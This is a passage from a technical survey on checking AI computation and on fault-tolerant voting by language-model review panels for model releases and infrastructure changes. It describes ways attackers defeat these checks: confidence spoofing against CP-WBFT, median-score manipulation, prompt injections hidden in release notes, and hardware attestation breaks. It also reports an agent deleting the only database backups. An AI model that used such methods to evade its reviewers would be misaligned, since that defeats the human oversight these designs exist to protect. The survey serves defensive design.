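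*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a design that works with ordinary floating-point models and checks randomly sampled blocks of the computation. If at least half of the computation is false, each sample has at least an even chance of landing on a false block, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The design guarantees nothing below that threshold, so at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the work or replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes more than six times as many samples.

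Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which usually affects most of a reply. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output, but an attacker could turn "reject" into "approve" with one such change.

### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove than inference because it involves far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations in one 512-token sample took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. A run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion samples of that length, so proving the whole run is not yet feasible.

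Refereed delegation is more practical here, since it adds only a second run and the overhead of reproducible arithmetic. But RepOps does not yet support training spread over several GPUs. The operator of a run like Covenant-72B could still have a second worker repeat a random fraction of the batches. This would catch a worker that cheats in most rounds, but would probably miss one that sends a single poisoned update.

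### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report which software they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on an Intel processor with Nvidia GPUs. The processor keeps a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host's operating system can't read or alter. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the loaded software, much like hashing a file, and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report, and the connections between the chips are encrypted. A user compares the reports with the expected values before sending any data.

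Attestation adds little to the compute a model needs because nobody has to repeat the computation or prove it correct. It also offers confidentiality, which most of the other methods do not. Anthropic describes using it both to protect model weights and to show that only trustworthy servers can read users' data.

In exchange, the user has to trust the chip maker. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this as moving the root of trust from the cloud provider's software to the vendor's hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to certify properties of large models, has to assume that the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU work as described. The attestation report also covers only the software's state at startup, so it can't reveal whether an attacker later exploited a bug in that software.

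This protection is a perimeter around a chip, and researchers broke through it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Several of the attacks need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists two from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists a similar attack called WireTap, along with attacks on AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that needs no physical access and extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives the keys that sign its reports. Anyone with that secret could sign a false report that an outdated machine has current firmware.

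Attestation is therefore weakest on machines owned by strangers, who can open the case, and those are the machines where a distributed system most needs it. It is stronger in a guarded data centre. If all four release nodes rely on one manufacturer's chips, a flaw in the chip design could also compromise all four at once.

### What each check establishes

| Method | What must hold | Extra cost | What a pass establishes |
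|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated execution with a majority vote | Most machines are honest and their results are comparable | A full run for each extra machine | The stated model gives this result |
| Refereed delegation | At least one machine and the referee are honest, and arithmetic is exact | At least one extra run, plus 58% to 126% for Llama models on A100s | The stated model gives this result |
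| Rerun with a tolerance band | The verifier is honest and has the model | One rerun | The result is within normal variation for the model |
| Random audit of 5% | The node cannot predict the audits | About 5% of the cost of checking everything | The node probably does not cheat often |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking program are sound | 41 to 94 times the computation | The committed integer model gives this result, as far as the proof covers it |
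| Hardware attestation | The chip's design, keys and physical protection are intact | Some loss of speed | The chip started the stated software |

Each of these results refers to a particular model, and the user must know that it is the right one. If the provider chose the commitment itself, a proof tied to it shows only that the provider ran whichever model it had committed to. Users of the inference servers should therefore compare the commitment with the one that the release nodes signed. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a similar use for auditors, who could confirm that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested.

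If attackers poisoned that model during training, its harmful answers will come with valid proofs. The same is true of a sound model that receives false input. For example, a reviewer can compute its answer correctly and still approve deleting a database that is in use, because the monitoring feed wrongly shows no traffic.

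## Language models as voters

The release nodes in the running example can check a file's hash with ordinary software, but some release rules call for judgement. A policy might require that a new model does not weaken a safety behaviour, or that the engineers' explanation of a change fits the test results. No simple program can apply such a rule, so a company might have a language model on each node read the evidence and vote.

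A vote among language models can fail in three ways, each with its own remedy. The models may never reach a decision. A compromised agent may steer the others towards the decision an attacker wants. Or the models may follow every voting rule and still approve an action that the policy forbids.

### Agents that cannot settle on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of language models an agreement problem with nothing at stake. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number to the others with a short justification and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

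The researchers first ran 600 games with no attacker, in groups of four, eight and 16 agents. The agents used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only 41.6% of the games succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. It also fell with group size, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Most of the failed games ran out of time, so the main problem was liveness. Warning the larger model in its prompt that attackers might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time the agents took to converge, even though every agent in those games was honest.

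Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. The attackers rarely got a group to stop on a bad result. They mostly kept it from finishing, which the stopping rule made easier. With four attackers among 12 agents, a game needs eight votes to stop, so if the attackers always vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

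These attackers were weaker than those in Byzantine theory, because they had to send the same message to everyone and the researchers tried only one strategy. Under the 3f + 1 bound, a group of 12 agents can tolerate at most three attackers, so four is just over the limit.

A very short program would win every game that has no attacker. Each agent sends its starting number to the others, and everyone adopts the smallest. A program could also get the honest agents to agree after one round despite these attackers. Each attacker must send everyone the same number, so all the honest agents see the same list and can adopt its median. This would not always meet the game's stricter definition of success, because the median might be a number that an attacker proposed.

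### A filter in front of the model

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a similar game against the theory. It used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and added a growing number of attackers. Every agent was connected to every other and saw only the proposals from the previous round. With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven attackers, but the models often failed to reach agreement when there were far fewer.

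The researchers then put a filter between the incoming messages and the model. It sorts the proposals and removes a fixed number from each end, as a trimmed mean does in training. The model sees only the remaining proposals and chooses its next number. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten games of each kind, with a filter that removed six proposals from each end.

| Attackers | Models alone | Models with the filter |
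|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when there were no attackers, presumably because the remaining proposals were close together and gave the models an obvious number to choose. With six attackers and no filter, the agents failed in every game, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas say that none of this contradicts the theory. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists for up to seven attackers, not that a language model with a sensible prompt will behave like that algorithm.

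The perfect scores come from small samples and attackers that were easy to filter out. Ten successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Each attacker was told to push towards the top or bottom of the range, where trimming removes values, and did not know about the filter. An attacker who proposed numbers inside the honest range could get past it, as Baruch and colleagues' small changes got past robust aggregation. On a second network, where some agents could not reach each other directly, the models agreed most of the time without the filter, and adding it helped little.

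All the models in these two studies are small by 2026 standards. The gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger models would agree more often. A company would still gain little by relying on language models to reach agreement, since a few lines of code can do it every time.

### Code for the protocol, models for the judgement

Ordinary software should run the protocol, with the model used only to assess each request. On each release node, the software verifies the request, collects the evidence and gives both to the model. The model may answer "approve", "reject" or "abstain". The software attaches the answer to the file's hash, signs it and sends it to the other nodes. It also runs the timers, counts the votes, and keeps a record that stops it from signing two versions under one release number.

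Fixed answers are easier for software to compare than free text. Two models might describe the same firewall change in different words, and software that compares their texts would find no match. He and Yu, who described the honest quorum problem, assume that a program can reduce equivalent proposals to one standard form, but they note that designers must justify this assumption separately for each application. It is easy to justify for a yes-or-no vote on a hash and much harder for a plan written in prose.

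Separating the model from the protocol software also limits the damage from prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the release notes and a model follows it. If that model were running the protocol, it might sign both versions or misreport other nodes' messages. If it only determines its node's vote, the attacker gains one wrong vote. An attacker who breaks into the machine still controls the software and the signing key.

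### Trusting the most confident agent

Some researchers have tried to protect groups of agents by giving more weight to those that seem confident. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version of this method works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. The 3f + 1 bound allows only two faulty agents in a group of seven.

Their method, CP-WBFT, has three steps:

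1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one that has a higher score than its own.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

The simpler way to get the confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. The other way is to use a probe, a small statistical model that estimates from the language model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues trained the probe on answers they had already marked right or wrong.

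The tests covered seven network arrangements and two sets of ten questions, one on school mathematics and one on which requests a model should refuse. With self-reported confidence, the group's answer was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. With the probe, the group's answer was right every time, even though the agents often disagreed. When they formed a chain, only three of the seven agents ended up with the right answer.

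### Why six faulty agents in seven does not break the bound

The faults in these experiments were mild. In the pilot tests that led to the method, Zheng and colleagues paired a stronger model with a weaker one, such as GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. A weak model may well be unsure of an answer it gets wrong, and a confidence score can pick that up, but an attacker has no reason to appear unsure.

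The task was also different, because each question had a right answer that a good agent could find without help. The 3f + 1 bound covers nodes that must reach the same decision relying only on each other's messages. With six faulty agents in a group of seven, only one agent is honest, so agreement among the honest agents is trivial and the bound does not apply.

The bound also covers every possible attacker, so success against one kind of fault cannot refute it. A slightly more determined attacker could defeat CP-WBFT. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and one attacker gives a false answer and claims a confidence of 1.0. Every honest agent that can see the attacker's message adopts the false answer, because its score is higher. Even if all six kept their own answers, the false one would win with an average confidence of 1.0 to 0.9.

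### Scoring the answer at the receiving end

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, raise the same objection and propose that each agent should judge its neighbours' answers for itself. In their method, self-anchored consensus, an agent ignores any confidence that the sender claims. In each round:

1. The agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
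2. It scores every answer it receives, and its own, by asking its model how likely each is to be correct.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It shows the remaining answers and their scores to its model, which may revise its answer or keep it.

F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Faulty neighbours include honest agents that make mistakes as well as attackers.

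Because agents discard answers, the network needs enough connections to keep useful information moving. Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. If F = 3 and seven agents are all connected to each other, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside it and the condition holds. With six agents the condition fails, because in two groups of three, each agent has only three neighbours outside its group and could discard all three of their answers. The network could then split into two halves that discard each other's answers.

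Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT in a group of four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the results when every agent could reach every other.

| | CP-WBFT | Self-anchored consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Group's answer correct, 100 mathematics problems | 43% | 80% |
| Strong honest agents correct on them, before and after | 81%, then 50% | 81%, then 78% |
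| Group's answer correct, 30 commonsense questions | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Strong honest agents correct on them, before and after | 85%, then 17% | 83%, then 82% |

CP-WBFT made the strong agents much worse than they would have been alone. Self-anchored consensus kept them at roughly their original level, but discussion with the other agents did not make them better.

The comparison is harder for CP-WBFT than for the new method because the attacker makes false claims of confidence, which the new method's agents ignore. The attacker did not target the new method's weak point, which is its scoring of answers. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that weak point either. It ensures that a reliable agent keeps only answers that it scored at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. A false proof that reads well may score higher than a correct one that reads badly, and an attacker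 could write an answer meant to manipulate the model that scores it.

The method also needs more computation. With n agents and T rounds it takes n(1 + 2T) model calls, so seven agents and three rounds need 49 calls instead of seven.

### Taking a median of the scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that separates the agents that write answers from the ones that judge them. Several workers answer a question at the same time, and a group of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores for each answer with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and picks the answer with the best result.

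The design avoids two drawbacks of voting on one leader's proposal. Compromised leaders can force the group to restart several times, which is slow when each attempt needs new model calls. A majority may also accept a mediocre proposal because it receives no better one.

Jo and Park assume that most of the evaluators are honest. An honest majority keeps the combined scores reasonable, but it does not always protect the choice between two answers. When each evaluator gives each answer a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and two compromised evaluators out of seven can sometimes shift it enough to change which answer is chosen.

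| | Honest evaluators | Compromised evaluators | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 | 0, 0 | 62 |
| Bad answer | 55, 58, 61, 64, 66 | 100, 100 | 64 |

Each column shows that all five honest evaluators score the good answer higher, yet the bad one wins. The honest scores for each answer are spread over about ten points, while the two answers differ by only two to five points, which lets the attackers reverse the order. Lee and colleagues likewise criticise the system as brittle when evaluators' scores vary a lot. If each evaluator had voted for one answer instead of scoring both, the good answer would have won by five votes to two.

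### Voters that follow every rule and are wrong

Agents can also endanger a decision without breaking the rules. In the honest quorum problem, which He and Yu illustrate with a deployment account that gains write access, the voters authenticate themselves, read the same evidence, sign one vote each and reply on time, but they are wrong about whether the change is allowed. He and Yu call such a mistake an epistemic fault, and treat it separately from a Byzantine fault because the voter follows the protocol.

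Their argument that counting votes cannot solve this resembles the one about Lieutenant 1. Suppose ten voters receive the same request and return the same signed approvals in two situations. In the first, the requested change respects the isolation boundary between two systems, while in the second it breaches the boundary and the evidence given to the voters does not reveal this. A rule that uses only identities, signatures and vote counts receives the same input both times, so if it approves the valid change, it also approves the invalid one.

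A system therefore needs a way to connect the votes to the facts. He and Yu list four possibilities: a program that can decide whether an action is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest voters will be wrong at the same time. Designers can use that limit to choose a voting threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an action needs approval from q of N voters. Let f be the largest number of compromised voters, and e the largest number of honest voters that will approve the same invalid action. Let u be the largest number of honest voters that will fail to support a valid action because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or give an answer the software cannot use.

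An invalid action can collect f approvals from compromised voters and e from honest ones. To block it, the threshold must satisfy

q > f + e.

Conflicting actions must not both pass, so the overlap between any two quorums, which is at least 2q − N voters, must be larger than f. This gives

2q > N + f.

The number e does not appear here, because a voter who is wrong still votes only once.

Finally, a valid action can count on only N − f − u approvals, because compromised voters may stay silent. It can pass only if

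q ≤ N − f − u.

These are the same conditions that He and Yu prove as theorems. The table applies them to ten voters, with two compromised (f = 2) and one honest voter that may fail to support a valid action (u = 1).

| Honest voters wrong together (e) | Approvals needed to block an invalid action | Approvals needed to prevent a conflict | Most approvals a valid action can count on | Thresholds that work |
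|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | None |

The rule against conflicting actions already requires seven approvals, so the system can tolerate up to four honest voters being wrong together without a higher threshold. If five are wrong together, every threshold either lets an invalid action through or allows the system to block a valid one.

An eleventh voter would help if it did not share the mistake made by five of the others. Requiring eight approvals would then block an invalid action, and a valid one could still count on getting eight. If the new voter does share the mistake, e rises to six and again no threshold works. Adding a twelfth voter that shares it would not help either, because each such voter adds one both to the approvals needed to block an invalid action and to the approvals a valid action can count on. Shared evidence creates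 the same obstacle for a panel of reviewers.

Combining the three conditions gives the number of voters a designer needs:

N > 2f + e + u and N > 3f + 2u.

If honest voters never err, e and u are zero, and the result is the familiar N > 3f. A cautious designer could treat every voter that might be wrong as fully compromised. For f = 2 and e = 3, that means tolerating five compromised voters, which requires 16 voters in total, compared with nine under the separate conditions.

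Under these formulas, the company also needs fewer voters if code runs the protocol instead of the models. Suppose a hidden instruction can fool three models, and no machine is compromised. If the models run the protocol themselves, they may sign conflicting votes, so f = 3 and the company needs ten voters. If software prevents conflicting votes, the fooled models can still approve a bad action or reject a good one. Then f = 0, e = 3 and u = 3, and seven voters with a threshold of four are enough. Designs with a small trusted device in each node achieve the same reduction, from 3f + 1 voters to 2f + 1.

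### Estimating how many voters will be wrong together

A company can choose f by considering its machines and administrators, but it has to measure e and u. He and Yu propose testing the whole panel on cases with known answers and counting how many honest voters approve the same invalid action. They set e so that this count exceeds it with only a small chosen probability, such as 5%. The protection against invalid actions therefore holds with high probability, while protection against conflicting actions is certain as long as f is right and honest voters sign only once.

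The measurement requires a lot of data when mistakes are serious. Suppose a company tests 500 invalid actions and the count never exceeds the chosen e. At 95% confidence, the true rate of exceeding e could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one invalid action in 170. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claimed rate of one in a million.

An attacker can also choose which cases to submit. A panel may do well on routine changes and badly on half-finished migrations or ambiguous rollbacks. If the test set contains mostly routine changes, the average will hide this weakness, and an attacker can exploit it by submitting an ambiguous rollback. A hidden instruction could make this much worse, because every voter reads it and e might include almost the whole panel.

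The result also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days and withdrawing the panel's approval at once if any model, data source or tool changes. They have not yet published measurements of e for real models. Their one worked example uses invented figures and has seven voters, one of them compromised. In it, seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so they would need seven approvals, but a valid action can count on only four. A mixed panel has e = 2 and u = 1, and works with a threshold of five. The example explains the arithmetic but is not evidence that mixing models lowers e by that much.

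### Whether classical guarantees still apply

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) overstates the problem when it claims that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable agents and so does not apply to networks of language models.

The classical theory puts no limit on what a faulty node may do, so it covers a language model that answers at random, lies fluently or obeys an attacker. The quorum argument requires only that honest nodes don't vote for two conflicting actions, which ordinary software can enforce whatever the model outputs. Classical tools can also work with language models. DecentLLMs uses a classical broadcast protocol to make sure that evaluators receive the same answers, and the filter that Anand and Pappas used comes from 1980s research on agreement.

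Determinism matters when replicas carry out a request, but they don't have to run the model at that point. Each node can query its model once, sign the answer and submit it as a vote. The replicas then agree on the list of votes and apply a fixed rule to it. Castro and Liskov handled clock readings in much the same way.

The assumption that every honest node judges validity correctly no longer holds when the voters are language models. Chu is therefore right to doubt that agreement among models makes an action safe, but the guarantee that they will not approve two conflicting actions still holds.

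### Semantic quorum assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier preprint by the same two researchers, describes a complete system for reviewing changes to cloud infrastructure. In one example, an agent that must free disk space finds a folder called "active" among the backups, takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. Ordinary access controls would allow this because the agent had permission to delete files and its command was correctly formed.

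In the proposed system, a change passes through five stages:

1. The agent submits the change in a fixed format, with conditions that must still hold afterwards and a signed record of the evidence it used.
2. Software estimates the possible harm and selects two, four or seven reviewers. They must come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
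3. Each reviewer examines the change in a sealed environment where it cannot alter anything, then signs a vote.
4. Software weights each approval by the reviewer's expertise and by a confidence score based on its past performance. A confident rejection from a critical role vetoes the change.
5. An execution gate, which alone has the power to make changes, works out again which reviewers should have voted, verifies their signatures and carries out the change.

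Estimated harm is based on the worst aspect of a change, not an average. Deleting one folder, for example, affects few machines and may need little authority, but it counts as high risk because nobody can undo it. Missing evidence raises the estimate further.

He and Yu tested a prototype on scenarios involving databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times.

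| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic quorum assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The median review took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the size of the panel, and cost about half a cent to eight cents. That is acceptable for a database migration or a model release, but too slow for decisions that a system makes thousands of times a second.

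Several features of the test probably make the system look better than it is. The single-model panel used only a compact model, while the mixed panels could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger reviewers rather than variety. He and Yu also wrote the scenario templates, the labels and the reviewers' roles themselves. One role is a specialist in backups, and several scenarios are about backups. When they replaced the specialist roles with a generic one, the panel approved 14.8% of the unsafe changes.

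The reviewers' mistakes also have to be at least partly independent. In a simulation that made their failures fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. The guarantees of classical theory hold even when one attacker directs all the faulty nodes. He and Yu describe the simulation result as a departure from that theory, which they mistakenly say assumes that nodes fail independently. They describe the theory correctly in their later preprint on the honest quorum problem.

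Both preprints and the one on the structural cut come from the same two researchers at OpenKedge.io and build on one another. The figures for semantic quorum assurance come from a prototype within OpenKedge's own framework, so they need independent testing on changes from a real company.

### Fixed checks outside the model

The policy rules in the table let through more than a third of the unsafe changes, but they worked without calling a model and rejected fewer safe changes than any other method. An attacker also cannot change a fixed rule's result with a well-written message, because the rule does not take prose as input.

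The rules checked only the structured request, while the reviewers also had the free-form evidence that came with it. For example, a rule could refuse to delete storage that lacked a backup tag, but couldn't detect that a folder with a misleading name held the last good backup.

He and Yu's labelling method suggests that better rules were possible. They identified unsafe changes by applying deterministic tests to the state of the system, the proposed change and the evidence, and then checked the labels by hand. A program with the same information could in principle have caught those unsafe changes without a vote. A company should write such a program for a hazard that its engineers already know about. For example, the program might block the deletion of any backup unless another one exists and has passed a restoration test. All honest nodes that run the check on the same correct data get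 the same answer, so e falls to zero for that hazard unless the program has a bug.

Models are more useful for hazards that no rule covers. He and Yu recommend keeping fixed policies as the first line of defence and adding the panel as a second. In the release example, software would check the hash, the test results and the version number, and the models would judge whether the engineers' explanation fits the evidence. The inference servers would require both to approve, so a unanimous panel could not override a failed check. The company could also set a fixed limit on how many servers may load a new version on its first day, which would contain the damage if the whole panel were wrong.

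These checks protect the system only if the component that carries out the action enforces them. He and Yu assume that the execution gate, its keys and the list of reviewers are sound. An attacker who controls the gate can make any change without any votes.

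## What must still be trusted or kept secret

In He and Yu's design, honest reviewers can outvote a compromised reviewer but not a compromised execution gate. The gate belongs to the trusted core, the parts whose compromise would defeat the design whatever the other nodes do. Every structural design has a trusted core, and a designer can find it by asking what an attacker could do with each part around the voters.

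### The parts around the release nodes

The company can replicate a part that must still be trusted, so that an attacker gains little by taking over one copy, or split the part's power among several holders who must act together. If it can do neither, it can only guard the part.

| Part | What an attacker who controls it can do | Best protection |
|---|---|---|
| The component that carries out approved actions | Act without approval | Replicate it, so that each inference server checks certificates for itself |
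| The service that admits nodes | Enrol enough nodes to form a quorum | Split it, so that a quorum of existing nodes must sign each change |
| The software update channel | Put the same malicious code on all four nodes | Split the signing key and update one node at a time |
| The administrator who replaces nodes or keys | Replace three release keys with their own | Split the power among several administrators |
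| The source of the request | Submit a harmful request in valid form | Split it between two people, then guard their machines |

Replicating the first part works for the fleet because an attacker who takes over one inference server affects only that server's users. Replication doesn't give the same protection against deleting a shared database, which happens once and in one place. The company can configure the database to require a threshold signature, so that the gate cannot authorise a deletion alone. The database software then replaces the gate in the trusted core.

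Changes to the node membership need as much protection as releases. The inference servers should accept a new list of release keys only if three of the four existing nodes have signed it. No earlier nodes can sign the first list, so staff have to install it by hand. If two nodes are lost at once, the remaining two cannot approve replacements, so the company needs an emergency procedure, which should also require several people.

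Updates are dangerous because they are meant to reach every node. If the company installs each update on one node and waits a few days before installing it on the next, a malicious update that someone notices in time compromises only one node. This also delays genuine security fixes. The tools that build the software can also be compromised. Obelheiro and colleagues cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, and suggest building the nodes' software with different compilers.

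The release nodes can verify that an engineer's key signed a request, but not that the engineer intended it. A second engineer on a separate machine makes deception harder. If the attacker deceives both engineers, the only remaining defence is the nodes' own checks of the file.

### One attacker with many nodes

Tolerating a limited number of compromised nodes gives little protection if an attacker can add as many nodes as they want. In an open training run, for example, one person can register under a hundred names. Douceur names this attack in *The Sybil Attack* and argues that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

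Vetted membership relies on such an authority. The release company can easily vet its four administrators because it knows them. Vetting is harder in large systems. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that somebody usually has to check applicants by hand or in person, and that the authority must also discover and revoke stolen identities. Douceur warns that some systems depend on an authority without stating it. For example, a network that identifies nodes by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses. In the Agora training run, the Authorizer checked each machine but not who owned it.

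Another remedy is to make each identity expensive. Douceur describes a puzzle in which the checker sends a random number and the newcomer must find values to place around it so that the hash of the whole ends in a set number of zeros. Finding them takes many attempts, while checking them takes one. The protection has several limits:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest permitted participant can hold 50 identities. *Distributed Computing Column 43* makes the same point about honest users with outdated PCs.
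- All identities must solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can solve them one after another and collect any number of identities.
- If participants accept newcomers that ten others vouch for, an attacker with ten identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can exploit vouching if the honest participants test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 90 honest participants and an identity is accepted once ten of them vouch for it. The attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with nine accepted identities. A system that tolerates one faulty identity in three would then tolerate only one faulty participant in 27.

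Covenant-72B imposed a cost of this kind by requiring eight high-end processors per participant, but a wealthy attacker could rent many sets.

With staked money, each participant deposits a sum, votes count in proportion to deposits, and the system confiscates the deposit of anyone who provably cheats. Splitting one deposit among a hundred identities therefore gains no extra votes. A deposit also can't back a second identity while it is locked up, whereas a computer can be reused once it has solved a puzzle. If honest participants have deposited €10 million, an attacker must deposit €5 million to hold a third of the total. This deters only attackers who expect to gain less than €5 million.

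Confiscating a participant's money requires proof of misconduct. Two contradictory signatures under the same release number are proof, but approving a bad file is not, because it may be an honest mistake. Confiscation also doesn't deter an attacker who steals a participant's key, because the money at risk belongs to the participant.

### A small trusted component in each node

Reaching agreement despite f compromised nodes takes 3f + 1 nodes in total, because a compromised leader can sign A for one honest node and B for another. Hybrid designs block this attack by giving each node a small component that works correctly even if the attacker controls the rest of the machine.

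Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reduce this component to little more than a counter and a secret key. Each time the node sends a protocol message, the component attaches the next number and authenticates the two together. It never uses a number twice or skips one. Suppose the leader's counter stands at 40:

1. The leader asks its component to certify A, which receives number 41, and sends it to node 2.
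2. It asks for a certificate for B, which receives number 42, and sends it to node 3.
3. Node 3 has not seen number 41, so it refuses to process 42.
4. The leader can send node 3 the missing message, which reveals A, or withhold it and stall. If it stalls, the other nodes replace it when their timers run out.

This allows a group of 2f + 1 nodes with quorums of f + 1. Any two quorums then share at least

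2(f + 1) − (2f + 1) = 1

node. That node may be compromised, but it can't give the two quorums conflicting accounts without exposing a gap or a contradiction, so one shared node is enough. The release company would need three nodes instead of four to tolerate one compromise, and five instead of seven to tolerate two. Veronese and colleagues' basic protocol also takes four message delays, compared with PBFT's five.

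The saving matters because, as Veronese and colleagues point out, a replica with its own software and management costs far more than its hardware.

*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes designs like this one, which detect conflicting statements, from designs that prevent them. To prevent them, the component derives each message's number from its place in the protocol, such as the release number and voting round, and refuses to certify a second message for the same place. A receiver can then accept a message without checking everything that came before it. But the component must contain some of the protocol's rules, which makes it harder to verify.

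### A boundary around a counter

Relying on a trusted component is still perimeter security, but the perimeter protects a counter and a key instead of a company network. Engineers have a realistic chance of verifying something that small. Bessani and colleagues list three conditions for trusting such a component: nothing can reach its protected resources except through it, no outside fault or attack can disturb it, and someone has validated it.

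Commercial hardware doesn't always meet these conditions. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor, can save its encrypted state to disk but cannot guarantee that the state it later loads is the newest. An attacker could have A certified as number 41, restart the component from a copy saved at 40, and have B certified as 41 too. Bessani and colleagues describe a system, Hybster, that avoids this by never writing the counter to disk. If the component stops unexpectedly, the node counts as failed. An administrator can save the counter before a planned reboot and restore it afterwards, which makes that administrator part of the trusted core.

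A second, hardware-protected counter can mark which saved state is current, but only if the software advances the counter before saving its state. *Chimera* (2026) explains that otherwise an attacker can create several saved states with the same counter value and later restore an old one.

Installing trusted components on only some nodes may achieve nothing for the fault budget. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, prove that with n nodes, m of which have trusted hardware, a system can tolerate f compromised nodes only if

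f < max(n/3, m/2).

The trusted hardware therefore increases the number of compromised nodes a group can tolerate only when more than two-thirds of the nodes have it. Because that number must be whole, the requirement can be stricter in practice. A group of ten tolerates three compromised nodes without trusted hardware, still only three when eight nodes have it, and four when nine do. Below the threshold, the hardware can still make the protocol faster.

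The result assumes the hardware works. Wen and colleagues leave rollback and side-channel attacks out of their model, and attackers have repeatedly broken the protected processors used for attestation. In a three-node hybrid group, an attacker who compromises one node and can reset its counter can make the two honest nodes accept different versions. A four-node PBFT group would withstand the same attacker. Verissimo and colleagues conclude that some operations are too critical to depend on a trusted component and still need protocols that work without one.

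### Running out of sound nodes

A fault budget sets the maximum number of nodes, f, that an attacker may control at once, but compromised nodes accumulate in a system that runs for years. Verissimo and colleagues use the term "exhaustion" for the point at which more than f nodes have failed.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any given node each month, independently of the others, and keeps it until someone restores it. The chance that a single node is compromised within a year is

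1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Now take four nodes with a budget of one. If nobody restores them, each is compromised by the end of the year with probability 0.718 and sound with probability 0.282. The budget holds only if no node or exactly one is compromised, so the chance of exceeding it is

1 − 0.282⁴ − 4 × 0.718 × 0.282³ ≈ 93%.

If the company restores all four nodes every month, the attacker must take two of them within the same month. The chance of that in any one month is

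1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5.23%,

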